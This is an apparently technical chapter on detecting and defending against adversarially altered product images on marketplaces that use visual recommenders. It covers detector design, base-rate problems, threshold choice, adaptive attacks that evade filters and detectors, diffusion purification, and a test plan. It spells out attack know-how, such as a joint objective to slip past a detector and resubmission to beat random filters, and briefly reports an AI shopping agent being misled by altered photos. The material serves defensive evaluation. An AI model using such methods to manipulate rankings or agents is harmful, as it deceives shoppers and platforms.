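A *detector* tests whether someone has adversarially altered an uploaded image, so that the platform can act on the listing or investigate the seller. A platform that only cleans its images can't tell which sellers altered them. A false alarm casts suspicion on an honest seller, and if most sellers are honest, even a low false-alarm rate produces many such cases.

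### A score has no label to check

Many detectors for image classifiers clean a picture and check whether its label changes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, used a filter T that reduces the number of grey levels and also smooths detailed pictures. Their detector flags a picture x if

C(x) ≠ C(T(x))

where C(x) is the classifier's label. A photograph of a zebra usually keeps its label after light blurring, whereas an attacked picture tends to lose its false label along with the fine noise. The detector found 95% of about 21,700 altered pictures, and 98% of its flags were correct.

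A recommender such as VBPR outputs a score for each user and item, not a label. Almost any cleaning of an image changes that score slightly, so a detector needs a rule for how much change is too much. An operator could apply the label test to ResNet50, originally a classifier, but an attack can change the score without changing the label, as in the four-item example.

### Comparing a picture with its reconstruction

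Yin and colleagues build their detector on their reconstruction network, T. If T removes an attacker's perturbation, it should change an altered picture a lot and an unaltered one very little. Comparing pixels would show this difference poorly, so they train a second network to measure it.

This network consists of a ResNet50, which turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, and two further layers, which reduce them to a vector z of 128 numbers. (One passage in the paper gives the length of z as 2,048.) The detector computes the distance

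D(x) = ‖z(x) − z(T(x))‖

and flags the picture if D(x) exceeds 0.2.

The detector can only find what T changes. If T leaves an attacked picture almost as it is, the distance stays small and the detector misses it. This seems possible for attacks that use diffusion models. The detector may also flag an unaltered photograph if T removes something from it, such as grain from a phone camera in poor light.

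### Three pairs to pull together and three to push apart

The detection network learns its distance by *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar vectors to pictures that belong together and dissimilar vectors to pictures that do not. For each training item there are four pictures: the honest one x, the altered one x*, and their reconstructions T(x) and T(x*). These form six pairs:

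| Positive pairs (pull together) | Negative pairs (push apart) |
|---|---|
| x and T(x) | x* and x |
| x and T(x*) | x* and T(x*) |
| T(x) and T(x*) | x* and T(x) |

The altered picture appears in every negative pair, so training gathers the other three pictures in one place and isolates x*.

For each pair, let c be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The loss for one item is

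L = −ln( Σ_pos e^(c/τ) / Σ_all e^(c/τ) )

The numerator sums over the positive pairs and the denominator over all six pairs. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in c. If all six cosines are equal, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With τ = 0.1, positive cosines of 0.9 and negative cosines of 0.5 reduce it to 0.018.

Because the loss adds up the positive pairs before taking the logarithm, one closely matched pair can make it small even if the other positive pairs match poorly. Suppose τ is 0.1, the two reconstructions have a cosine of 1, and the other five pairs have a cosine of 0. The loss is then 0.0001, which leaves training almost nothing to correct, yet an unaltered upload is as far from its reconstruction as an altered one is. The detector's accuracy suggests that training did not produce this result. Anyone rebuilding the detector could prevent it by computing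 a separate loss for each positive pair.

Training uses cosines, but the threshold of 0.2 applies to Euclidean distance. For vectors of length 1, the distance D and the cosine c satisfy D² = 2 − 2c, so a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.98. If nothing fixes the length of the vectors, the distance also depends on that length, which the loss does not control. A team that retrains the detector will therefore probably need a new threshold.

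### What joint training contributes

The contrastive loss also trains the reconstruction network, T, to remove the perturbation, because the loss falls as T(x*) moves closer to the original image and away from the altered one.

When Yin and colleagues removed the detector and its contrastive loss, HR@10 on Amazon Men under PGD with a budget of 16 fell from 0.272 to 0.166. The effect must come from the loss during training, because the detector does not change the images when the system is running. The contrastive loss may help because it compares images at the final stage of ResNet50, which produces the 2,048 features the recommender uses. The perceptual loss compares them only at intermediate stages.

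The result is harder to interpret because Yin and colleagues train the reconstruction network first, then train the detector on top of the finished network for about two epochs. Under that schedule, removing the detector could not affect the reconstructions. They mention fine-tuning the parts together but give no details, so a team that follows only the published schedule may not get the benefit.

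The detector depends on the reconstruction network. When Yin and colleagues removed the perceptual loss, detection accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.2%, nearly tripling the error rate.

### Accuracy on a balanced test

The test set held 1,000 unaltered and 1,000 altered pictures. The unaltered ones showed items that had played no part in training the reconstruction network. Yin and colleagues do not say whether this was also true of the altered ones. They trained the detector only on FGSM pictures with a budget of 16 and compared it with ADDITION, a detector for classifiers that they adapted to recommenders. The accuracies were:

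| Budget ε | Amazon Fashion, ADDITION | Amazon Fashion, Yin and colleagues | Amazon Men, ADDITION | Amazon Men, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.1% | 95.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| 32 | 94.1% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| 64 | 95.7% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

With 2,000 pictures, the margin of error is about ±1 percentage point, so the two methods perform about equally well at a budget of 64. The detector seems to work as well against PGD as against FGSM at the same strength, because its accuracy in the PGD ablation on Amazon Men was also 94.6%.

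The table stops at 8, but Liu and Larson's attack with full access did most of its damage to VBPR at a budget of 4. On Amazon Men the detector loses more than six points as the budget falls from 16 to 8, and it would probably lose more at 4. Yin and colleagues tested promotion attacks, the kind a dishonest seller would choose, only against reconstruction, so how often the detector catches them is unknown.

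### The comparison with ADDITION

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ADDITION*, designed a detector that first adds random noise to a picture, with a strength chosen for that picture, to drown out any perturbation. It then removes both kinds of noise and compares the labels before and after. Yin and colleagues kept the two noise steps and replaced the label comparison with a rule about scores. A picture counts as attacked if

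|s − s*| / s > 0.2

where s and s* are the item's scores before and after the attack. A platform never sees the version from before the attack, so in practice it would have to use the score of the cleaned picture as s.

Percentage change is a poor measure for VBPR scores. In the four-item example, the altered picture raises item D's score for the first user from 1.3 to 2.3, a change of 77%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking the same, but the change is now from 11.3 to 12.3, or 9%, and the rule misses it. For the second user, D's score goes from −0.2 to −0.7. Dividing by the negative score gives −250%, which the rule also counts as no attack. ADDITION might have done better with a rule based on the item's change in rank, so the comparison does not show which way of cleaning pictures is better for detection.

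Yin and colleagues also tested whether the detectors mistake harmless noise for an attack. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels to unaltered pictures and added these pictures to the Amazon Fashion test. Their detector classified 95.2% of the pictures in the expanded test correctly, and ADDITION 72.1%. If that test consisted of the 2,000 pictures from the last row of the table plus 1,000 noisy ones, ADDITION wrongly flagged about 75% of the noisy pictures and their detector about 6.5%.

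This is an advantage, but noise that strong is obvious, and few sellers would upload such a picture. Compressed and retouched photographs are far more common. Yin and colleagues name JPEG compression as an example of an innocent change but leave it for future work. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark of harmless corruptions that includes blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, but its results table covers only Gaussian noise.

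### When altered pictures are rare

Half of the pictures in the balanced test were altered. Suppose instead that a platform receives a million uploads, that 1 in 1,000 is altered, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of altered pictures and 5% of unaltered ones. It would flag 950 of the 1,000 altered pictures and 49,950 of the 999,000 unaltered ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pictures would be altered.

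The equal error rates are an assumption. Accuracy on a balanced test is an average over both kinds of picture, and very different detectors can share the same average. Each detector in this table would score 95% on a balanced test:

| Honest pictures flagged | Altered pictures missed | Altered pictures caught | Honest pictures flagged, of 999,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
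| 5% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 910 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 901 | 999 | 47% |

An operator comparing detectors should therefore ask for the false alarm rate and the detection rate separately. Overall accuracy on real uploads wouldn't help either, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Security researchers know this problem as the *base-rate fallacy*. Stefan Axelsson applied it to the detection of computer intrusions in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that most machine-learning detectors still raise false alarms in about 1 of 100 harmless cases, and that only rare exceptions reach 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands raised far more false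 alarms on live data than the team had expected, which they traced to the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of flags that are right, together with recall, the share of attacks caught. It adds that precision is misleading if the test contains an inflated share of attacks, as a half-and-half test does.

Other evidence can raise the base rate before the detector runs. The attack by Cohen and colleagues requires uploading nearly the same picture hundreds of times, which few honest sellers would do. If 1 in 10 pictures from sellers who upload this way is altered, the same detector, with its 5% error rate, will be right about 68% of the pictures it flags. The detector may be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for screening every upload.

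### Choosing the threshold

Yin and colleagues chose 0.2 by looking at the distances of clean and altered pictures from Amazon Men and picking a point that balances the two error rates. This suits a test with equal numbers of each. For a platform, let π be the share of altered uploads, A the cost of a false alarm and B the cost of a missed attack. The total cost is lowest if the platform flags a picture only when

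p_altered(D) / p_honest(D) > ((1 − π)/π)·(A/B)

The left side is how many times more common the distance D is among altered pictures than among unaltered ones. With π = 0.001, the right side is 999 if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful, the right side is still about 10. A threshold that balances the error rates will usually be much too low by this standard.

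It is easier to start from an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. *MagNet* (2017), an earlier detector for classifiers, also measures how much a picture changes under reconstruction. It sets its threshold from a chosen false alarm rate, which requires only unaltered pictures. For a rate of 0.1%, the operator could compute D for 100,000 unaltered pictures and set the threshold at the distance that only 100 of them exceed. Testing the detector on altered pictures then shows how many attacks it still catches.

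The calibration pictures have to be unaltered, and a random sample of the catalogue may include altered ones. If 1 in 1,000 catalogue pictures is altered, a sample of 100,000 includes about 100 altered pictures. Those could make up most of the top 0.1% of distances and push the threshold so high that the detector misses the attacks it should find. Photographs that the platform took itself or got directly from manufacturers are safer. The calibration set must also be large enough, because even if a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 unaltered pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

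Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe two mistakes of this kind from a competition to detect fake images of faces. They tuned one threshold on 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images and chose a setting that flagged 825 more of the fakes (16.5%) and 392 more of the real images (19.6%). The setting looked better because they had counted flags instead of comparing rates. It worsened their results on the official test, where real images mattered more.

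Their other mistake was to keep an old cut-off for a distance in feature space, a measure that the detector of Yin and colleagues also uses. In a pilot with 100 images per category, the distance separated adversarially altered images from all the others without error. When they recomputed the statistics behind it for the full test set of 24,404 images, the average distance grew almost sevenfold, and the old cut-off caught none of their own 1,002 altered images.

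Yin and colleagues write that their detector transfers to other datasets without further training. Their evidence comes from two collections of Amazon fashion photographs. These probably look much alike, yet accuracy at a budget of 8 differed by seven points. A marketplace with different kinds of images, such as one for second-hand furniture, should therefore set its own threshold.

### Compressed, resized and retouched pictures

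Ordinary processing can look like an attack to a detector, because it also adds or removes fine detail. Kim and colleagues built one detector from the way eight deepfake detectors respond when an image is cropped. In early tests it had an AUC of 0.98. They then ran it on the competition images and grouped the false alarms by JPEG quality, which they estimated from the visible blocks that compression leaves:

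| Estimated JPEG quality | Real images | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The detector of Yin and colleagues works differently and may handle compression better, but a test without compression cannot show whether it does. False alarms of this kind also affect some sellers more than others. A seller who exports every photograph from the same app at low quality could have the whole shop flagged, while another with a better camera never has an image flagged. An operator should therefore report the false alarm rate separately for each kind of processing, since an average would hide these differences.

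Compression can hide attacks too. Kim and colleagues also measured how much a single deepfake detector's raw output, a continuous number like a recommender's score, changes when a filter smooths the image. The size of the change separated altered from clean images with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the attack, but this separation broke down at JPEG quality 70. The test set therefore needs compressed versions of both altered and clean images.

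Unaltered and altered training images should go through exactly the same processing steps. *Stay-Positive* (2025) examines detectors of AI-generated images that had learned to treat traces of WEBP, a common compression format, as a sign of a real photograph. One of them also struggled with fake images that had been shrunk, because its training data contained many shrunken real ones. A platform could make the same mistake if it took unaltered images straight from its servers and altered ones from the attack program, because the detector might then learn to recognise the platform's own file processing.

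Resizing and cropping matter most if the platform compares a picture with an earlier one, as when a seller replaces an item's photograph. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, measured distances between pictures and their originals in the feature space of a public image network. One measure, which compares the pictures patch by patch, perfectly separated 100 altered pictures from mildly compressed or slightly shrunken ones. Its AUC fell to 0.75 when the harmless changes included cropping, because the patches no longer lined up. A measure that summarises the whole picture reached an AUC of 0.989 in the same test. For the same reason, a platform that uses Yin and colleagues' random resizing step should compute D before it.

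Sellers brighten and sharpen pictures, cut out backgrounds and add text. This retouching is harder to simulate than compression, so the test set should contain real examples from the platform's own uploads. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) proposes a detector that can classify unintentional noise, such as compression, separately from clean and attacked images. That could help a platform, which needs to know why a picture looks unusual before it accuses anyone.

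### What to do with a flagged picture

Yin and colleagues measured how often the detector is right and how well the recommender works with reconstructed pictures, but they did not test what happens when a platform acts on the flags. It has four main options:

| Response | Cost to an honest seller | What an altered picture still gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the upload | Has to supply another photograph, which may be flagged again | Nothing, until the next attempt |
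| Hold it for review | A delay before the item goes on sale | Nothing, unless the reviewer passes it |
| Rank the item without its image | Loses the visual part of the score | Nothing from the picture |
| Rank it by the reconstruction | A small change in features | Whatever the reconstruction leaves in |

Rejecting flagged images is hard to justify when fewer than 2% of them are altered. In the example above, it would block 49,950 unaltered images to stop 950 altered ones. Attackers would also learn immediately which versions failed, making it easier to find one that evades the detector.

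Reviewing the 50,900 flagged pictures would take about 424 hours at 30 seconds each, and it may not work because a reviewer cannot see a change of four grey levels. The seller's upload history and the picture's effect on the ranking would be more useful evidence than the picture itself. To measure that effect, the platform can count how many users have the item in their top 20 with the uploaded picture and how many with its reconstruction, then review the items with the largest difference first.

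Ranking an item without its image does more harm when the item has few or no sales. An established item keeps γ_u·γ_i, but a cold item under the simplified VBPR gets a score of 0 from every user, the same as any other new item. Results for item content in general show how much accuracy can depend on it. On cold items in an Amazon dataset, *A Multimodal Single-Branch Embedding Network for Recommendation* (2024) reports an NDCG@10 of 0.0125 for matrix factorisation, barely above the 0.0110 of a random order, and 0.1479 for a model that uses item content. *Disentangling and Generating Modalities for Recommendation in Missing Modality Scenarios* (2025) finds that recommenders built on images and text lose significant accuracy when either is missing.

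A platform can reduce this loss by preparing the recommender for missing pictures. *Single-Branch Network Architectures to Close the Modality Gap in Multimodal Recommendation* (2025) describes models trained on only some of an item's information at each step, which did significantly better than conventional models when information was missing. For VBPR, a platform could more simply give the item the average image features of its category, so that it would be ranked as if it looked like a typical shoe or jacket until its picture was cleared.

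Ranking a flagged item by its reconstructed image harms honest sellers least. In the tests described earlier, reconstructing unaltered images hardly changed the recommender's accuracy. If that holds on the platform's own data, the platform has little reason to wait for a flag. It can rank every item by its reconstruction and still show shoppers the original.

The detector then matters mainly for attacks that reconstruction cannot undo. Yin and colleagues suggest that reconstruction is more important at small budgets and detection at large ones. A platform could apply this by using two thresholds. If an image scored above the lower one, the platform would log the flag and look for a pattern across the seller's uploads. If it scored above the higher one, set for very few false alarms, the platform would switch the item to the category average and ask for a new photograph.

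## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

The results so far for AiD and for Yin and colleagues' framework come from attacks that did not account for any defence. A seller who suspects that the platform filters uploads can look for a picture that keeps its effect after filtering. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to try to defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

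### Why an unaware attacker proves little

A defender needs to know the most harm that any altered picture a seller could upload would do after passing through the defence. Harm can be measured, for example, as the number of users who see the item in their top 20. An attack finds one picture, so the harm it does is only a lower bound on this maximum. The bound is loosest when the attacker ignored the defence.

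Suppose an attacker can add either a fine pattern of noise, which raises an item's score by 5, or a coarse one, which raises it by 1. Without a defence, the attacker picks the fine pattern. The platform then adds a filter that removes 98% of the fine pattern and 10% of the coarse one. A test that uses only the fine pattern would measure a gain of 0.1. But an attacker who knows about the filter switches to the coarse pattern and gains 0.9. The filter still helps a lot, but the attacker gains nine times as much as the test suggested.

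Finding the better picture takes little extra work when the filter T is an ordinary neural network. The gradient of the defended score is

∇ₓs(u,i) = (∂T/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x̂)ᵀ Eᵀγ_u, with x̂ = T(x)

This is the gradient of the white-box attacks with one more factor, for the filter. Backpropagation handles it in the same backward pass.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker knows nothing about the defence. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters.

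### Neither paper reports an attack through its own filter

Merra and colleagues made their test images before they trained AiD, so the attack could not have been adapted to AiD. They leave stronger attacks that might break it to future work.

Yin and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but they list access only to the purchase data, the images, the recommender and the feature extractor, not to the reconstruction network or the detector. In their diagram of the attack, the gradient runs back from the ranking loss through VBPR and ResNet50 only.

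Both papers therefore tested their defence against an attacker who knew nothing about it. However, both defences use parts from image classification, where other researchers have attacked those parts directly.

### The guided denoiser

AiD takes its U-Net and its feature loss from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser to restore a classifier's internal response to the clean image, and it won the defence contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

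Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of 4, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0%. The attack also succeeded every time at making the classifier output a label chosen in advance.

Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their white-box attacks were "oblivious", meaning the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence.

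AiD adds a second loss term that keeps scores close to their original values. That term covers only the altered pictures in the training set, none of which came from an attack on AiD, so there is little reason to expect it to remove the weakness. A seller's gain is harder to predict from results on classifiers.

### Random resizing and masked gradients

Yin and colleagues' optional last step, random resizing and padding, follows a defence for classifiers that Xie and colleagues published in 2018. Their defence enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. Under Xie and colleagues' strongest attack, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They thought an attack covering many more random patterns would be computationally impossible.

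Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging over the randomness, a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). At each step the attacker draws K random transformations t₁ to t_K and follows the gradient of

(1/K) Σ_k J(t_k(x′))

J is the attacker's objective, as before. New random draws at each step keep the picture from being fitted to only a few patterns. With a budget of 8, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random trials.

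Xie and colleagues' version of the random step has 12,528 combinations of size and position, compared with 819 in Yin and colleagues'. An attacker should find the smaller set no harder to average over. This puts the framework's results under PGD in doubt, because the defended recommender did worse than chance without the random step.

Random resizing is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but small changes to the image can still fool the recommender. Randomness makes each gradient unreliable. Rounding can also mask gradients. If a platform rounds pixel values to multiples of 8, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere.

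Attackers can get around rounding by applying the real operation on the forward pass and treating it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. For a filter g that leaves pictures nearly unchanged,

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

This is the simplest case of *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Athalye and colleagues used it to circumvent JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Liu and Larson tested those two methods on pictures that the attacker had already finished, so the methods' successes against EXPA may not hold against a seller who plans for compression.

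Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. The better of them kept 47% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, gave no further protection when added to an adversarially trained classifier. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) got consistent gains by placing denoising blocks inside an adversarially trained network, in tests of up to 2,000 attack steps. These results favour making a recommender's extractor robust over relying on a filter in front of it.

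An evaluator can look for five signs of masked gradients:

- An attack with one step does better than one with many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random search finds harmful pictures that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

The third sign needs adjusting for recommenders, since there may be no picture that would rank an item above an established rival. A workable substitute is to score the item with every other photograph in the catalogue in place of its own. An attack with an unlimited budget should at least match the highest of these scores.

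Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although it does not cover every case of masking.

### Attacking filter and detector together

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them, although a few forced the attacker to make larger changes. The least effective detectors used a second neural network to recognise altered images. One such network found 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

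Weak attacks can also make a detector look better than it is. Another detector found 99% of the pictures made with simple methods such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train found 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pictures. Yin and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM alone. It also worked against PGD, but they did not test it against an attack designed to evade it.

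For that detector, which flags a picture x′ if its distance D(x′) from its reconstruction exceeds 0.2, a joint attack could maximise

Σ_u γ_u·E f(T(x′)) − c·max(0, D(x′) − 0.2)

The first part raises the item's score after filtering, and the second penalises pictures that the detector would flag. If the weight c is too small, the detector catches the picture, and if it is too large, the attack hardly promotes the item. In Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack on a detector based on randomness, the detector still caught 60% of the pictures because the attack's objective was badly scaled. A better objective fooled the detector 98% of the time. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because it was poorly designed, even when the defence is weak.

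The filter and the detector may share a weakness rather than make each other harder to beat, because a perturbation that T leaves in place both escapes the detector and keeps its effect on the score. Athalye and colleagues also cite work by Carlini and Wagner showing that MagNet, the earlier detector that compares pictures with their reconstructions, is not robust.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret may not help much. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half, trained one protected model on each half, and attacked the second model using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against unprotected models. A seller could try a similar attack using public product photographs and a defence's published description.

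### Diffusion purification in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an upload and lets a diffusion model remove it, is harder to evaluate. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes a lot of memory. Evaluators therefore often used approximate gradients, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

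In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) store only the intermediate images and recompute each step during the backward pass. They tested DiffPure, the best-known purifier, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The first two results in the table come from earlier papers.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients, as DiffPure's creators reported | 70.6% |
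| DiffAttack, which uses a substitute objective | 46.9% |
| Exact gradients, judged by one purification | 45.7% |
| Exact gradients, judged by the average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 89% with one purification and 93% with 50. DiffPure thus loses about half of its accuracy under attack, while the guided denoiser's accuracy fell to zero.

Computing gradients as if the defence did nothing works for JPEG but is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that these purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient. Compression and simple smoothing filters change their input much less. The same study finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction. Exact gradients can be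 easier to compute for newer purifiers such as *NADD* (2026), which uses 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that judging each altered picture by a single purification also underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits a picture. If a picture gets past a random filter 20% of the time, an attacker who uploads it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it past at least once, provided the platform draws new noise each time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) find in *DiffBreak* that diffusion purification collapses under an evaluation that accounts for randomness and resubmission. They argue that a gradient attack in effect takes control of the diffusion model and makes it produce the harmful picture.

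Their attack also has a version that makes *low-frequency* changes, which vary gradually across the picture, unlike FGSM's fine-grained changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The newer purifier it proposes held up substantially better.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the test setting closest to a real online shop. They built web pages with five product cards each and asked an AI shopping agent to choose a named product. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 grey levels, a visible change that still left the product recognisable. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier with four denoising steps, and DC-4+ is the same purifier with more noise over most of the page.

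| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost most of its benefit when the attacker knew the defence. The diffusion purifiers kept much more of theirs, and DC-4+ did best, though it modestly reduced clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues call the accuracies measured against aware attackers upper bounds. Their attack averaged over only two random draws per step, so a more thorough one might do more damage. The test used 60 pages, so the 95% interval for DC-4 against an aware attacker is wide, from 45% to 70%.

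Their experiments also show that a pixel attack can survive ordinary upload processing. One attack, which they optimised against random compression, resizing, noise and blur, succeeded on 37 of 60 undefended pages, and on 31 after the photograph had been shrunk by half, compressed with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged again. The pixel attack that failed on re-encoded video covers may not have been optimised for such processing. An attacker who does not know the exact settings can often succeed by covering a wide range of them. In a separate test on photographs containing text, with a budget of 8, strong JPEG compression kept accuracy at 70.6%, but accuracy fell to 58.5% when the attacks included one designed for compression that strong.

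None of these studies tested VBPR or another recommender that ranks a catalogue. Their results support diffusion purification as a better candidate than JPEG, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how many users would see a promoted item.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that few sellers have the access these attacks assume. In the NIPS 2017 contest, entrants had to prepare attacks without access to the defences. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), both the guided denoiser and random resizing withstood the existing transfer attacks there, which reuse images computed on other models.

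A private filter in front of the extractor would also interfere with Cohen and colleagues' black-box attack, because the part of the gradient that the seller computes with the public extractor would no longer be exact. The seller could estimate the gradient over the pixels, which would take many more queries, or train a substitute filter and hope that it behaves similarly. If the platform's filter barely changes pictures, the seller might also do well enough by ignoring it. Nobody has measured how many more uploads the seller would need with a filter in place.

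Athalye and Carlini are sceptical of this kind of reply. In their experience, defences that fail when the attacker has full access also tend to fail without it. Athalye and colleagues add that a realistic attacker should at least know the architecture and the training method, and be able to query the system. But a shop can limit queries, whereas researchers attacking a classifier on their own computer can query it freely. Even the original attack needs hundreds of uploads for one item and one user, so doubling that number could matter if the shop counts uploads per seller.

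Computing time is a weaker barrier. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that computed gradients through a whole diffusion purifier and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards, or 96 card-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per card-hour, it would cost $192, which a commercial seller could afford.

A filter that a determined expert can beat may still be worth running, because it stops copied attacks and slows down custom ones. It needs to be combined with upload limits. The platform should also process each file only once and reuse the stored result if a seller resubmits it, so that the seller doesn't get another random draw. The check for resubmitted files has to catch near-duplicates too, because a seller can get around an exact match by changing one pixel.

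### A test plan for a recommender

The plan below extends the earlier measurement protocol to include attackers who know the defence. It applies to a filter, a detector or both.

1. **Fix the defence first.** Settle the network's parameters, the random steps and the detector's threshold before computing any attack. If the team changes any of them afterwards, it has to attack the new version from the start.

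2. **Test three levels of knowledge.** Start with pictures computed on the undefended recommender. Then give the attacker a substitute filter trained on different photographs, and finally give the attacker everything except the random draws.

3. **Attack the whole pipeline.** The gradient should run from the item's score back through the extractor, the filter, any random step and the upload processing. Use exact gradients wherever possible and BPDA for JPEG and rounding. For random steps, average over about 20 draws and check whether more draws strengthen the attack.

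4. **Include the detector in the objective.** Try several values of the weight c. One useful method is to find a picture that promotes the item first and then adjust it until the detector accepts it.

5. **Check the attack itself.** Run it for more steps until its success stops rising, try several random starting points and look for the signs of masked gradients. For each item, keep the most harmful picture that any attack found. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the items, both average 50%, but a seller who can try both succeeds on all of them.

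6. **Use attacks that the defence has not seen.** A filter trained on INSA and PGD should also face low-frequency changes, altered styles and pasted pictures of bestsellers. Diffusion-made pictures from IPDGI and AUV-Fusion belong in the test too, in versions that aim at the defended score as well as in their published form.

7. **Vary the budget.** Use 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels for pixel attacks, and ask people whether the diffusion-made pictures still show the product honestly.

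8. **Simulate a seller.** Run a black-box attack with 10, 100 and 1,000 uploads under the platform's real limits. Count it as a success if any accepted upload promotes the item, including a repeated one.

9. **Rank against the full catalogue.** Report the attacked items' HR@k and the accuracy of ordinary recommendations, and for a detector the share of attacks it catches at an affordable false alarm rate.

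10. **Compare with simpler defences at equal cost.** Lin and colleagues match defences by how much accuracy they lose on clean inputs. A platform can do the same with JPEG compression, a robust extractor and a recommender without images.

The team should define failure in writing before seeing any results. A reasonable limit for promotion is the exposure a seller could get by uploading another honest photograph of the same product, since no filter can prevent that. If an attacker with full knowledge exceeds this limit at a budget of 4 or 8, the defence does not protect against insiders and leaks. It may still protect against ordinary sellers if the simulated seller stays below the limit with the number of uploads the platform allows. Even if the attack fails on all 300 items in a test, its true success rate could be as high as 1%.

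The defence also fails if JPEG compression gives equal protection for the same loss of accuracy, or if the defended recommender, when attacked, is less accurate than one that doesn't use images. If altered images computed on the undefended model do more damage than those from the adaptive attack, the evaluator has to fix the adaptive attack before judging the defence.

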